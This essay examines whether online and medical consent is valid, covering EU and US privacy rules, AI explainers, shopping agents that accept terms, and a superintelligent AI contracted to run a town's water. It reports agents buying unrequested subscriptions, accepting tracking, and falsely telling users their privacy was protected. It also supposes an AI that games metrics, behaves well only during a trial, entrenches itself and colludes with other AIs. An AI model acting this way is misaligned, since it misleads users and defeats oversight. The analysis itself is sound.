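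The available evidence comes from other settings. Lage and colleagues found that three-quarters of the policies proposed by citizens' assemblies had the support of more than 90 percent of members. Zhou and colleagues found that people negotiating privacy settings for connected devices reached agreement in 97.5 percent of scenarios, in a little over three minutes on average. These results are encouraging, but people may find it easier to agree about a device than about what every AI company in the country can do with their photographs.

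An assembly could achieve much better disclosure and understanding than any website, because its members have days to learn about a single request. But someone who has never heard of the assembly has not authorised anything. Kyi and colleagues compare their proposal to democracy and trade unions, which suggests that "collective consent" is a kind of lawmaking. Lawmaking may be a good way to set rules for data, but a company could not truthfully tell an individual user that she had agreed to them.

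If an assembly of 100 represents a country of 60 million and 75 members approve a use, about 15 million people would get a default they oppose. They could opt out, but only if they knew about the default and took the trouble. Assemblies are meant to solve the problem that people often do neither. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal reduces individual choice and is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific. They suggest that assemblies could instead recommend options for individuals to accept or change.

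A company could also keep submitting updated versions of a rejected proposal to new assemblies. If 70 percent of the population would support a use after hearing the arguments, a random assembly of 100 people would still reach the 75 percent threshold about one time in six. Even with only cosmetic changes between attempts, the company would have a slightly better than even chance of approval from at least one of four assemblies. An assembly system would therefore need a limit on repeat requests.

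### Rules that do not depend on a click

The European Union is considering such a limit for cookie banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the part about data. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that, under this position, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. It would not need consent for certain advertising cookies, such as those that limit how often a person sees the same advertisement.

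The Council would also let companies develop and run AI using personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many companies already rely on this basis for training, but its legality has been disputed. None of these data rules is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and would then have to negotiate with the Council. The Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

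These changes would reduce requests for consent, but a company that no longer has to ask can still do what it wanted. The proposals would treat the woman who put her holiday photographs online in 2003 very differently. The imaginary assembly would forbid a start-up from training AI on them. Solove would probably say that her old agreement did not cover the training. Under the Council's text, the start-up might be allowed to train on them without her agreement if its interest in doing so outweighed her interests.

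Data-minimisation laws are more restrictive because they limit companies to the personal data they need. Many American states define need by the purposes a company has disclosed, so the company can collect more by adding a purpose to a notice that hardly anyone reads. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, defines it by the product or service the customer asked for. A company may collect sensitive data, including precise location, only if it is strictly necessary for that product or service, and may not sell it at all.

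In Maryland, then, the weather app's company could not sell its user's precise location even if she had agreed to the terms, whether or not she read them and wherever the company put the button. But the law counts a location as precise only if it places someone within 1,750 feet, so it does not cover records of which town she is in, though a broker may still learn something from them. A legislature also has to name the dangerous kinds of data in advance, and few lawmakers would have thought to list purchases like the cotton balls that revealed the shopper's pregnancy.

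### The charge of paternalism

A user who has read about location brokers and doesn't mind them might prefer a free app to one that costs $3 a month, but Maryland's law denies her that bargain for her own good. Solove takes this objection seriously. People often decide with poor information and under pressure, and if the law overrode consent whenever that happened, they would rarely be free to decide anything.

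Chomanski and Lauwaert's article *Online consent* strengthens the objection. They argue that people have a right not to know, and that someone who legitimately exercises this right before clicking "I agree" can give valid consent without being informed. If they are right, skipping the terms can be a real decision, and a law that overrides the consent interferes with that decision.

Solove replies that societies already limit such choices without much complaint. Shoppers can buy unhealthy food but not contaminated food, and people can ride motorcycles, but manufacturers have to meet safety standards. These limits also make it safer not to know. A shopper can ignore the small print on a tin of soup because the law already bans the worst things that could be in it. People who accept online terms have much less of this protection, so a person who uses her right not to know takes a bigger risk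 than she probably realises.

Some of the restrictions protect people other than the user. Her location records may reveal where her partner sleeps, and her photographs show friends who never agreed to the terms. A rule that protects these people isn't paternalistic, even if it stops her from making a deal she wants.

This reply works best for uses that hardly anyone would accept if they understood them. It is weaker where informed people disagree, as they do about advertising in exchange for free services. In those cases, the law could forbid the use by default and let people opt in through a slow, separate request. Some people would still click through the request without thinking, but far fewer than accept a paragraph buried in the terms.

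Replacing consent with rules also gives companies a reason to influence the rules. The Commission's original proposal included Article 88b, which would have let people set their cookie choices once in the browser and required websites to respect them. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, calls it the package's only proposal that was not mainly for the benefit of companies, and reports that the Council moved to delete it after intensive lobbying. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*, reports that nineteen groups have asked for its return. People who don't have time to read a privacy notice are unlikely to have followed this, so they depend on groups like these to follow it for them.

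## Using AI to explain terms or accept them for someone

AI can read every document that a website asks someone to accept, whereas campaign groups can only follow a few laws on people's behalf. The 1,462 privacy policies in McDonald and Cranor's estimate contain about 3.7 million words, which a language model (an AI system trained to read and write text) could read in an afternoon. For most people, reading the terms is not worth the time and effort, but it may be worthwhile if a machine does it.

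Whether it helps to have an AI read the terms depends on what the AI does next and for whom. It can explain the terms to the person who has to decide. A hospital or company can use it to ask for that person's consent. Or the person can let it accept terms for her, perhaps without ever seeing them herself.

### Explaining the terms

Most tests of AI explanations come from medicine. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found the explanations mostly accurate. In one study, 84 percent of physicians thought GPT-4 had described some radiology procedures accurately enough. But the text was usually too difficult to read. The recommended level is American eighth grade (age thirteen or fourteen), and in one comparison even the model with the most readable text wrote for people two or three years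 older.

Asking for plainer text makes answers easier to read but sometimes lowers their quality. In one of the studies, it brought ChatGPT's answers from a twelfth-grade level to below eighth grade while the quality stayed high. In another, the simplified text was 44 percent more readable but scored 12 percent lower for quality. In a third, ChatGPT made up 37 percent of its references. Most of these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so they probably make fewer such mistakes.

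There is less evidence on whether AI improves patients' understanding. In one randomised trial, patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than those who had only a doctor. In a trial with men considering a vasectomy, clinicians scored the men's understanding at an average of 8.8 with AI and 6.7 without it, but the scores were based on the clinicians' impressions. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that, in a survey, more than 80 percent of participants said they understood a cancer trial better after reading GPT-4's summary of the consent form. That is weak evidence, since people in Emanuel and colleagues' experiment felt well informed even when they were not.

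GPT-4 also made errors in that study when it went beyond the text of the form. Similar errors in a contract summary could be expensive. A customer who reads in a summary that she can cancel within thirty days, when the contract gives her no such right, is worse off than if she had read nothing and assumed the worst.

Developers have built similar tools for online terms. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) describes one that gives each policy a risk score and warns users as they browse. The paper also cautions that language models may misread or oversimplify legal language, and that vague policies limit what anyone can infer. Better models will not solve the last problem. If the weather app's notice reads "We share your location with partners", a model cannot work out from it who the partners are.

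When the facts are in the document, AI has an advantage over a notice of any length because people can ask it questions. *Demo* (2025) presents TOSense, a browser extension that answers questions about a site's terms of service. A violinist could read a one-page summary of a drug trial and then ask what the drug might do to her hands. This partly avoids Nissenbaum's transparency paradox, since the summary can be short while the details remain available. But she has to think of the question. The tool could raise it for her if it knew she played the violin, but then she would have given personal information to another company.

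People may agree to terms they don't understand even after an explanation. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes an experiment in which 293 parents looked at a children's learning app, with its privacy policy in one of six designs, and then took a quiz. Some of the designs used highlighting or plain-language explanations. Three of the six made anyone who scored below 80 percent review the policy and try again. Under the other three, 97.3 percent of the parents who scored that low consented anyway. An AI explainer would probably need a similar check, but a company that wants users to agree has little reason to add one.

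### Seeking consent for a hospital

Hospitals already delegate much of the consent process, often to junior doctors who may know little about the operation. The 2023 article *Consent-GPT* suggests giving part of this work to a language model. The model could have more up-to-date information than a junior doctor and could adjust the risks it describes to the patient's age and health. It would also have more time. In a survey of 550 British surgeons, nearly half said they finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less.

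In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) tested what the British public thinks of the idea. They asked 376 people to read about Robin, a patient who needs keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder. Everyone read the same conversation about the risks, benefits and alternatives, but roughly a third believed Robin was talking to the surgeon, a third to a junior doctor, and a third to an app called Consent-GPT. In every version, Robin signed a form and the surgeon checked it before operating.

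Participants then imagined that a known complication had occurred and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that Robin would be justified in suing the hospital. They gave one rating supposing that Robin had heard about the complication beforehand and another supposing that Robin had not.

| Who asked for consent | Agreed the consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process | Justified in suing, risk disclosed (median) | Justified in suing, risk not disclosed (median) |
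|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 20 | 81 |

Failing to mention the risk raised the median by more than 60 points whoever had asked for consent, while swapping a human for the app raised it by 10 at most. So the public seems to care much more about whether the hospital disclosed the risk than about who disclosed it. People did like the app less, and more than a third of those who read about it would have been dissatisfied. One participant thought the AI "probably explained it more clearly than a real doctor would". (GPT-4 had in fact written the conversation in all three versions, including the surgeon's lines.)

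These opinions about an imaginary patient cannot settle whether the consent was valid. They fit Millum and Bromwich's view fairly well, since a machine can disclose a risk as well as a person can. On Beauchamp's view, someone would also have to find out whether Robin understood. An AI system might learn to notice a wrong answer, as the nurse who telephoned cancer patients presumably could. Allen and colleagues assume that a clinician would still assess the patient's capacity and take responsibility for the consent.

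A hospital has some reason to want its patients to understand what they agree to, if only to avoid lawsuits, but a company that sells location data has much less. According to a summary by the IEEE Computer Society, the paper *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* warns that AI systems can get personal information from people in unexpected and even manipulative ways. An AI system that asks for consent on a company's behalf could learn which explanation persuades each customer to agree, which a cookie banner can't do.

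### Where in a purchase the user agrees

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as filling in forms, accepting terms or buying things. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) notes that Dots and Meta's Muse can book a flight without supervision, from comparing prices to paying.

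Suppose a woman asks such an agent to book her a weekend in Lisbon. The purchase might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What she has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Months earlier, she accepts the agent's own terms unread and connects her email and bank card | To use the agent |
| Instruction | She types "Book me a weekend in Lisbon next month for under $600" | The destination, the month and the most she will pay |
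| Search | The agent clicks "Accept all" on a travel site's cookie banner | Nothing |
| Choice | It picks a ticket that is cheaper because it is non-refundable | Nothing about refunds |
| Personal data | It gives the airline her passport details and passes her name and dates to a hotel's booking agent | That the airline and hotel will need some details |
| Acceptance | It ticks a box that says "I agree" to the airline's conditions | Nothing about the conditions |
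| Report | It tells her that the trip is booked | Nothing, because it is too late |

She agreed to buy a trip when she gave the instruction. The only act that looks like agreement to the airline's conditions came later, when she wasn't there. If the conditions include an arbitration clause, she knows even less about it than someone who ticks the box herself, since that person at least knows there are conditions.

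She did give the agent authority to settle some of the details. Someone who tells an assistant to book a trip presumably lets it choose the seat, and perhaps choose between two similar hotels. By the reasoning Dougherty applied to surprises, her instruction covers the sorts of thing she would have had in mind. A non-refundable ticket is a borderline case, and "book me a weekend" is hard to read as permission for advertisers to track her.

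Agents can also interpret an instruction too broadly. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, built a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and told agents to look for any sweepstakes and sign the user up. The prompt included a card number in case the agent needed it. The only sweepstakes on the site required a paid subscription. Few people who ask to enter a prize draw are willing to pay any price to do so, but agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought the subscription in all ten trials, and one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven.

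Kochar and colleagues built a prototype travel agent that avoids this. The user decides whether the agent may go ahead with each type of action or must ask her first. If she has stated no preference, the agent asks. She might let it search freely but require it to ask before buying anything non-refundable or sending her passport details.

The drawback of having an agent ask before it accepts terms is that the user may get a lot of questions. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) sorts agents by how much they do alone, from those that fill a shopping basket and wait for a "yes" to those that complete a whole chain of transactions. At the lowest level, confirmation keeps the decision with the user. But in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), the law firm Proskauer expects users who grow accustomed to their agents to start approving purchases without checking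 them. Answering the agent would then be much like clicking "I agree" on unread terms. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent handles routine privacy choices and passes unclear or risky ones to the user. This would reduce the interruptions, provided the agent could tell which choices were risky.

### When the agent's click binds the user

American law had rules for machines that make contracts long before language models existed. Every state except New York, which has its own similar law, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by a person. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN law, a contract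 doesn't lose its force merely because an electronic agent formed it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

Proskauer and *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American privacy think tank, both say that AI agents probably fit the definition. If so, the airline's conditions could bind the woman going to Lisbon even though she didn't read them and nobody read them for her. The official comments on UETA say that the necessary intention comes from the "programming and use of the machine". That made sense for a warehouse computer that reordered boxes when stocks ran low, because its owner had decided in advance what it would buy. It makes less sense when one company programs an agent, someone else uses it, and the agent chooses how to carry out a vague instruction.

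UETA removes an objection to electronic contracts but leaves the rest of contract law in place, so a company still has to give adequate notice of its terms, and a court can still refuse to enforce grossly unfair ones. It's unclear how the notice test would apply when an AI agent accepts the terms, because a faint grey sentence that a careful person would miss may be as legible to software as any other text. If courts asked what the agent could read, people might lose protection by using one. Rida thinks that European law, at least, should keep an ordinary human as the standard.

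An agent may also exceed its instructions. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and gets a pair costing £250. It reads UETA as generally holding the user responsible, though the user may then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. In Europe, Rida explains, a representative's act binds the user only within the authority the user gave, unless the seller had good reason to think the authority was wider. The EU's planned digital identity wallets could show a seller what the agent is authorized to do, such as spend up to €100.

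UETA also protects people from some mistakes. As the Future of Privacy Forum reads it, a person can cancel an automated purchase if she had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and a company cannot remove this right in its terms. This is one reason many shopping agents still ask for confirmation. The provision seems to have been written for someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a seller's website, so it is unclear whether it applies when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. It would not help someone whose agent booked the right trip but accepted an unwelcome arbitration clause, because the booking contains no error to correct.

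### What agents do with cookie banners

Cookie banners are a small test of how agents treat a request for consent that has nothing to do with their task. Nitu and colleagues put three kinds of banner on their copy of the newspaper site and asked agents to summarise the main article. They ran ten trials for each model and banner. The figures show how often the agent accepted all the cookies:

| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
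|---|---|---|---|
| A strip along the bottom that visitors could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A box that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A box with openly manipulative wording | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Each banner had an "Accept all" button, but refusing meant opening a further screen of detailed settings, which no agent ever did. Two of the three models accepted tracking even when they could have ignored the banner and read the article. The manipulative box, which claimed that 97.3 percent of users chose "full activation", deterred every model. So the agents resisted crude pressure but mostly accepted a polite request that made refusing slightly harder, as people tended to do in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment.

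OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models, and ten trials on an imitation website were weak evidence anyway. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent on 445 real websites. They had told it to visit several pages on each site and dismiss anything that got in the way. It made 273 clicks related to consent. It explicitly accepted 201 times, clicked something vaguer such as "OK" 47 times, opened the settings 23 times and refused once.

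In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, mostly for advertising, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and used an American connection, so the results are weak evidence of how Dots or Muse would behave. It was following its instructions, which were to clear the banner away, and accepting is usually the quickest way to do that. *BrowserArena* (2025), which tests how well agents navigate the web, evaluates them on whether they closed the banner and finished the task, so an agent that accepted all tracking could score as well as one that refused it. Developers who train agents to do well on such tests have no reason to expect them to refuse tracking.

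Sakib and colleagues recommend that agents let users decide how to handle consent. This should be easy to provide and would serve users better than the current banner. A person who dislikes tracking could say so once, and her agent could make the extra two clicks on every site for her. The browser setting that the EU's Council moved to delete would have done much the same.

### Trusting the delegate

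The best case for letting agents accept terms is that they could both read the terms and bargain over them. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers and brokers now give mostly to the wealthy. Agents could compare companies' standard terms, challenge unfair charges and organise users to leave a company together.

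AI agents might even restore the informed minority. A bad term that raises a seller's margin from $19 to $20 per customer stops being profitable once one customer in twenty leaves over it. If that many customers used agents that read the terms and went elsewhere, the seller would have to drop the term for everybody. This would work only if the agents refused bad terms, which the agent in Sakib and colleagues' study almost never did, and if another seller offered better ones. A seller who could recognise agents might also offer better terms only to them, or block them, as some websites already try to do.

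All of this assumes that the agent is competent and on the user's side. Someone who cannot judge the terms has to judge the agent instead, and she may be no better at that. She probably accepted the agent's own terms without reading them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that such terms use language too difficult for many users to understand and fully consent to. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products and found that companies stated the default for only 40 percent of the privacy settings and requests they offered.

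People trust others to read for them. A house buyer can reasonably sign a contract on her lawyer's advice, even if she understands it no better than before and can't assess legal work. The lawyer has passed an examination and holds a licence that a court or regulator can take away. The lawyer must put the client's interests first and may not secretly take the seller's side. A client can sue a negligent lawyer, and in most American states the lawyer cannot have the client waive that right in advance unless another lawyer advises the client. The lawyer must also ask what the client wants and explain enough for the client to make the important decisions.

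People who use AI agents have few of these protections. Proskauer points out that a developer could program an agent to favour a particular shop even when the user would get better value elsewhere. It found that companies selling early AI gadgets used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did and to ask users to cover claims arising from their use. A lawyer who treated a house buyer this way could lose her licence. Nobody licenses agents to accept contracts, and a developer can replace an agent's underlying model overnight, so last year's test results may be for a different product.

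Users cannot safely rely on the agent's own account of its work either. *AgentTell* (2026) reports that an agent's choice of which link to click can reveal private information about its user to a website, even when the agent has been instructed to protect her privacy. The agent often then assured the user that it had protected her privacy. The test websites were simple and artificial, but the result is a good reason to check an agent's actions as well as its summary. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, adds that a person supervising an agent may see only the final result, even if the problem arose several steps earlier.

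Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes that agents keep better records. He once built a system that logged which version of a company's terms each user had accepted, and found that the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen. The records proved only that users had accepted the terms. He argues that an agent could record its view of every clause, dispute the ones it objects to, and cite the relevant clause each time it acts. Such a record could help a court or an auditor. But the agent writes the record itself, and most users would not read it, just as they do not read the terms.

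Records would help users more if independent testers examined them and developers had to pay for any losses the testers found. A legal duty of loyalty, like the one Solove proposes for companies that hold personal data, could bar developers from taking a seller's money to steer users. With those protections, a user could trust an agent for roughly the reasons she trusts a lawyer, without understanding the contract or the software. The protections would be harder to apply to an agent whose work no human tester could check.

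For small purchases, a lawyer may be too strict a standard for judging an AI reader. Nobody hires a lawyer to read the terms of a weather app, so the alternative to even a mediocre AI reader is no reader at all. If the AI misses a clause, the user is usually no worse off than she would have been without it. She is worse off if she lets it accept agreements that she would have refused or never come across, or if she trusts it with more money because she believes it has read the terms.

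She can protect herself from some of this without having to judge the agent. If she gives it a prepaid card with $600 on it, it cannot spend more than that, even if it acts against her interests or makes mistakes. She has no similar safeguard for her right to sue or her location records, and an agent can sign those away in a purchase that stays within its budget.

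## Bargains with AI systems that understand far more than people do

A $600 prepaid card limits a shopping agent because the agent cannot get around the card. People could not count on such limits with an AI far more capable than they are, and that AI might be the other party to the bargain instead of their assistant.

Suppose a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, offers to supply a town of 10,000 households with electricity for fifty years, at a price that saves each household $800 a year, or $8 million in total. In return, it will run the town's water network, including the reservoir, pumps and treatment plant, and use spare water to cool its computers. Today a company would have to sign the contract, because AI systems cannot make enforceable contracts. A council could easily be tempted by such an offer, but it would struggle to find out what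 it was agreeing to.

### Options that people have no concept of

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could never have dreamed of and that human concepts fit badly. He cannot give an example, since anything he could describe would be something people can conceive of. Instead he imagines humans who serve ants, and tries out rules the ants might want them to follow. The last column applies each rule to the town:

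| Rule | What the humans do for the ants | The same rule for the water network |
|---|---|---|
| Do only familiar tasks | They build bridges and kill anteaters, but never learn what disease is killing the colonies | The AI runs the pumps and never looks for new contaminants |
| Seek as much reward as possible | Killing anteaters satisfies them, so they farm anteaters | The AI earns a fee for each repair, so it lets pipes burst |
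| Only give information | They can report where food is but cannot explain infection | The AI warns of dangers that the engineers cannot understand |
| Act only in recognisable ways | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal drug | The AI may close a valve but not use an unfamiliar treatment |
| Leave sacred things alone | They take over other planets to protect unchanged ant hills | The AI leaves the pipes alone and does as it likes elsewhere |
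| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light | The AI decides what residents would want if they understood |

A careful lawyer would foresee the burst pipes. But the ants could not have forbidden anteater farms, because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could have explained the farms to them afterwards. The council's contract would have the same gap, because it could forbid only the harms that someone can think of, such as poisoning the water or cutting off customers who pay late. The council could also limit the AI to actions its engineers recognise, but it would then lose much of what makes the AI useful, as the ants lost the antifungal drug.

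People are better placed than ants, since they can ask questions and learn. Conitzer considers a milder case in which AI is smarter than everyone, but people could still understand any one topic after enough study, perhaps with an AI's help, and so have a useful say. He doubts that this would happen, partly because quantum physics, after a century, still seems close to the limit of what people can comprehend. This is weak evidence, because physicists make excellent predictions with quantum theory without agreeing on what it means, and a council does not need an intuitive grasp of everything either. How much the town can agree to depends heavily on which of these cases it is in.

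### What the town could consent to

The capacity to consent depends on the decision. A ten-year-old can choose her lunch but cannot take out a mortgage. The council members and voters pass the ordinary tests of capacity, since they can weigh evidence and make a choice, but every adult may be as unable to consent to this offer as a ten-year-old is to a mortgage.

Disclosure may not be enough to make an advanced AI system understandable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) distinguishes opacity, where a system's workings are hidden, from incomprehensibility, where people could not follow them even if they were published. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a program called COMPAS to help sentence offenders, although its developer kept the workings secret. The developer could have ended that opacity by publishing the code. If an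 AI's reasoning involves steps that no human mind can follow, publishing it will not make it understandable.

The AI would have to simplify, and so choose what to leave out. According to Millum and Bromwich, a party who knowingly withholds something relevant controls the other's decision. An AI that could predict how each summary would change the vote could hardly avoid controlling the result, even if it meant well.

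The residents would understand part of the deal. They know that the AI will run the pumps, which includes lowering the pressure at night or replacing an old main. That description does not cover actions that nobody in the town could describe, just as Cameron's "yes" to a surprise did not cover a punch. So the town's consent might be valid for an ordinary water service but not for everything the AI could do with the network.

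Poor households can accept a generous offer voluntarily, because it is not a threat. The AI might still manipulate the vote by finding the argument that works best on each resident. Refusing could also become harder if neighbouring towns accept and employers move there for the cheap power.

A vote would clearly authorise the contract on behalf of the town. But a child born on the day the council signs will be fifty when it expires, and will never have had a say in it.

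### Safeguards that depend on the same ability

Rost argues that theories of legitimate authority have assumed what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough likeness between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. John Rawls held that political power must rest on reasons that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit wanted citizens to be able to contest what the powerful do. Joseph Raz thought people could properly defer to an authority whose reasoning they didn't understand, but only if they could judge its record.

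Central banks show how this works when the gap in understanding is modest. Legislators may not understand a bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head, and choose someone else when the term ends. If the bank is secretive, the other checks still work. Rost claims that these checks would fail together under a superintelligent AI, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves.

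Suppose the town has five safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 2 percent chance that the AI can outwit everyone involved, the risk that all five fail is at least 2 percent, or at least 2,000 times as high.

Rost's argument is partly true by definition, since he calls a gap "radical" when it defeats oversight. The practical question is whether people can still check a particular AI doing a particular job. Supplying water is a job people can check fairly well, because anyone can see whether water comes out of the tap, and chemists can test it.

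A trial period would catch honest mistakes, such as a pumping schedule that leaves the houses on the hill dry. It would be much less useful against an AI that plans to exploit the town later. Suppose the council thinks the AI has a 50 percent chance of keeping the bargain. If a trial would expose an AI that meant to break the bargain four times out of five, and a sincere AI would always pass, a clean trial would raise the council's estimate to 83 percent. But if an AI that meant to break the bargain knew it was on trial, it would behave well until the trial ended, so a clean trial should leave the estimate at 50 percent.

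Rost points out that the AI could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. If the council counted complaints, for instance, the AI could reduce them by being pleasant to callers.

A cap on losses can make it sensible to accept an outcome nobody can imagine, but only if losses cannot exceed the cap. The town could have an insurer hold $50 million to pay for damage. That money could repair many pipes, but it could not undo lead poisoning in children. The contract could also limit results instead of methods, for example by setting a maximum level for each contaminant, whatever the cause. This is an improvement because nobody has to foresee what the AI will do. However, the town would have to own the testing equipment, and an AI that knew what the town measured could stay within every limit while causing harm that nobody was measuring.

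The right to leave becomes less valuable as the town grows dependent on the AI. Suppose leaving would cost $4 million after one year, and the cost rises by $4 million a year as the old engineers retire and the AI replaces equipment they knew how to work. After ten years, leaving would cost $40 million. The AI could then impose almost $40 million of losses before the town would be better off leaving. The right to leave now only limits the town's losses, and the AI can raise that limit by making itself harder to replace.

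The town could limit the cost by keeping its engineers and having them run the network without the AI for one week a year. At $2 million a year, this would use up a quarter of the savings. After twenty years without trouble, some councillor would surely propose to stop paying for it.

Independent inspectors could test the water and audit the accounts. If they had to approve each change to the network in advance, they could reject any change they didn't understand, which would again give up much of the AI's usefulness. Or they could accept the AI's explanation, which would leave them relying on the party they were supposed to inspect.

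An AI adviser as capable as the first AI could close the gap if the town could trust it, but that is the same difficulty as with any delegate. The two AIs might even side with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a program called FairBot in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Their institute proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AIs could reach agreements in a similar way, by reading each other's minds, and that people could not join in.

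Still, an adviser may be the town's best safeguard if its job is to find faults that people can check. It might tell the engineers that a certain valve setting draws sewage into the main, and they could test this without understanding how it found out. Advisers from rival developers, paid for each fault they find, would also have some reason not to collude. Rost likewise thinks that several AIs with different aims might check one another. But this approach works only for faults that an adviser can demonstrate to people.

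Rost describes three ways the AI's job might grow, even if all the safeguards held at first. The council might hand over the drains because the AI has managed the water so well. During a flood, the AI might take charge of the roads, and the council might approve this afterwards because it saved lives. Since new houses need water, the AI might also start to influence where people can build. Each step could be sensible and have the council's approval, but after enough of them the AI would be running much of the town without anyone having voted for that.

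### The claim that nobody could validly agree

Rost cites Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares as prominent researchers who regard developing superintelligent AI without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. Their own arguments differ from his description and from each other.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that the decision to build such systems is so momentous and irreversible that it "should be made deliberately by humanity as a whole", and not by default in a race between companies and nations. He allows that people may eventually choose to build them, once they know how to do it safely and can govern them. So he objects to a few companies deciding for everyone, and a proper collective decision could meet that objection.

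In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people letting a young AI grow into a superintelligent one in exchange for a promise to spend part of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. They think the AI would break the promise, because it would probably not value promises for their own sake and nobody could punish it. Even if some AIs would keep their word, people could not tell which ones.

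They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. A dealer who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. Asking the AI for tools to check its honesty would not help the town, because the town could not tell whether the tools worked.

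The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to arguing that consent is impossible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he says that people cannot predict what a smarter system will do. He describes one future in which people are alive and safe but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. In an article for the magazine *Nautilus*, Yampolskiy and a co-author say that controlling superintelligent AI would require being able to explain and predict its choices. Yampolskiy (2013) noted in a blog post that societies ban or restrict some research because of what it might do to the test subjects.

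Together with the Nuremberg Code, these points suggest an argument that anyone who imposed a superintelligent AI on people would wrong them. The people living under it would be subjects in an experiment whose hazards nobody could explain to them, so they could not give valid consent. The argument applies even if the AI is honest and courts can enforce its promises, because the AI might still be impossible to understand.

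The argument has two weak points. First, the Code requires disclosure of the hazards that one could reasonably expect, and the first people to take a new drug can consent although some of its hazards are unknown. Second, acting without consent is not always wrong. Towns chlorinate water without asking each resident, for good public health reasons. But residents can vote out a council that gets chlorine wrong, and the next council can change the dose. If an AI became impossible to remove, people would lose that remedy, and the argument would be much stronger.

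### Agreeing with the ignorance in the open

By Villiger's reasoning about patients, the council could perhaps consent if it knew it could not foresee everything and had some reason to think the losses would be limited. Steinberg would instead look for protection in the institutions around the agreement. Either way, the AI has to be honest about how much the town doesn't know, and someone other than the AI has to be able to enforce the limits.

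The AI may have a very good idea of what will happen to the town, whereas neither Villiger's patient nor her doctor knows how taking psilocybin for the first time will change her. If the AI told the town only "There are effects you cannot foresee", it would be telling the truth but hiding what it knew.

An honest AI could do much better than that. Even if it could not explain its reasoning, it could still forecast results in familiar terms, such as "I expect that within fifteen years you will no longer be able to run the network without me." Such a forecast would be useful to a council, but the council would have to trust it because it could not check it.

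The fair-transaction model would require more of the AI. Under this model, a researcher may rely on a "yes" that she obtained fairly and reasonably believes. An AI that could see exactly what the council had misunderstood could not claim to reasonably believe that the council had agreed to it.

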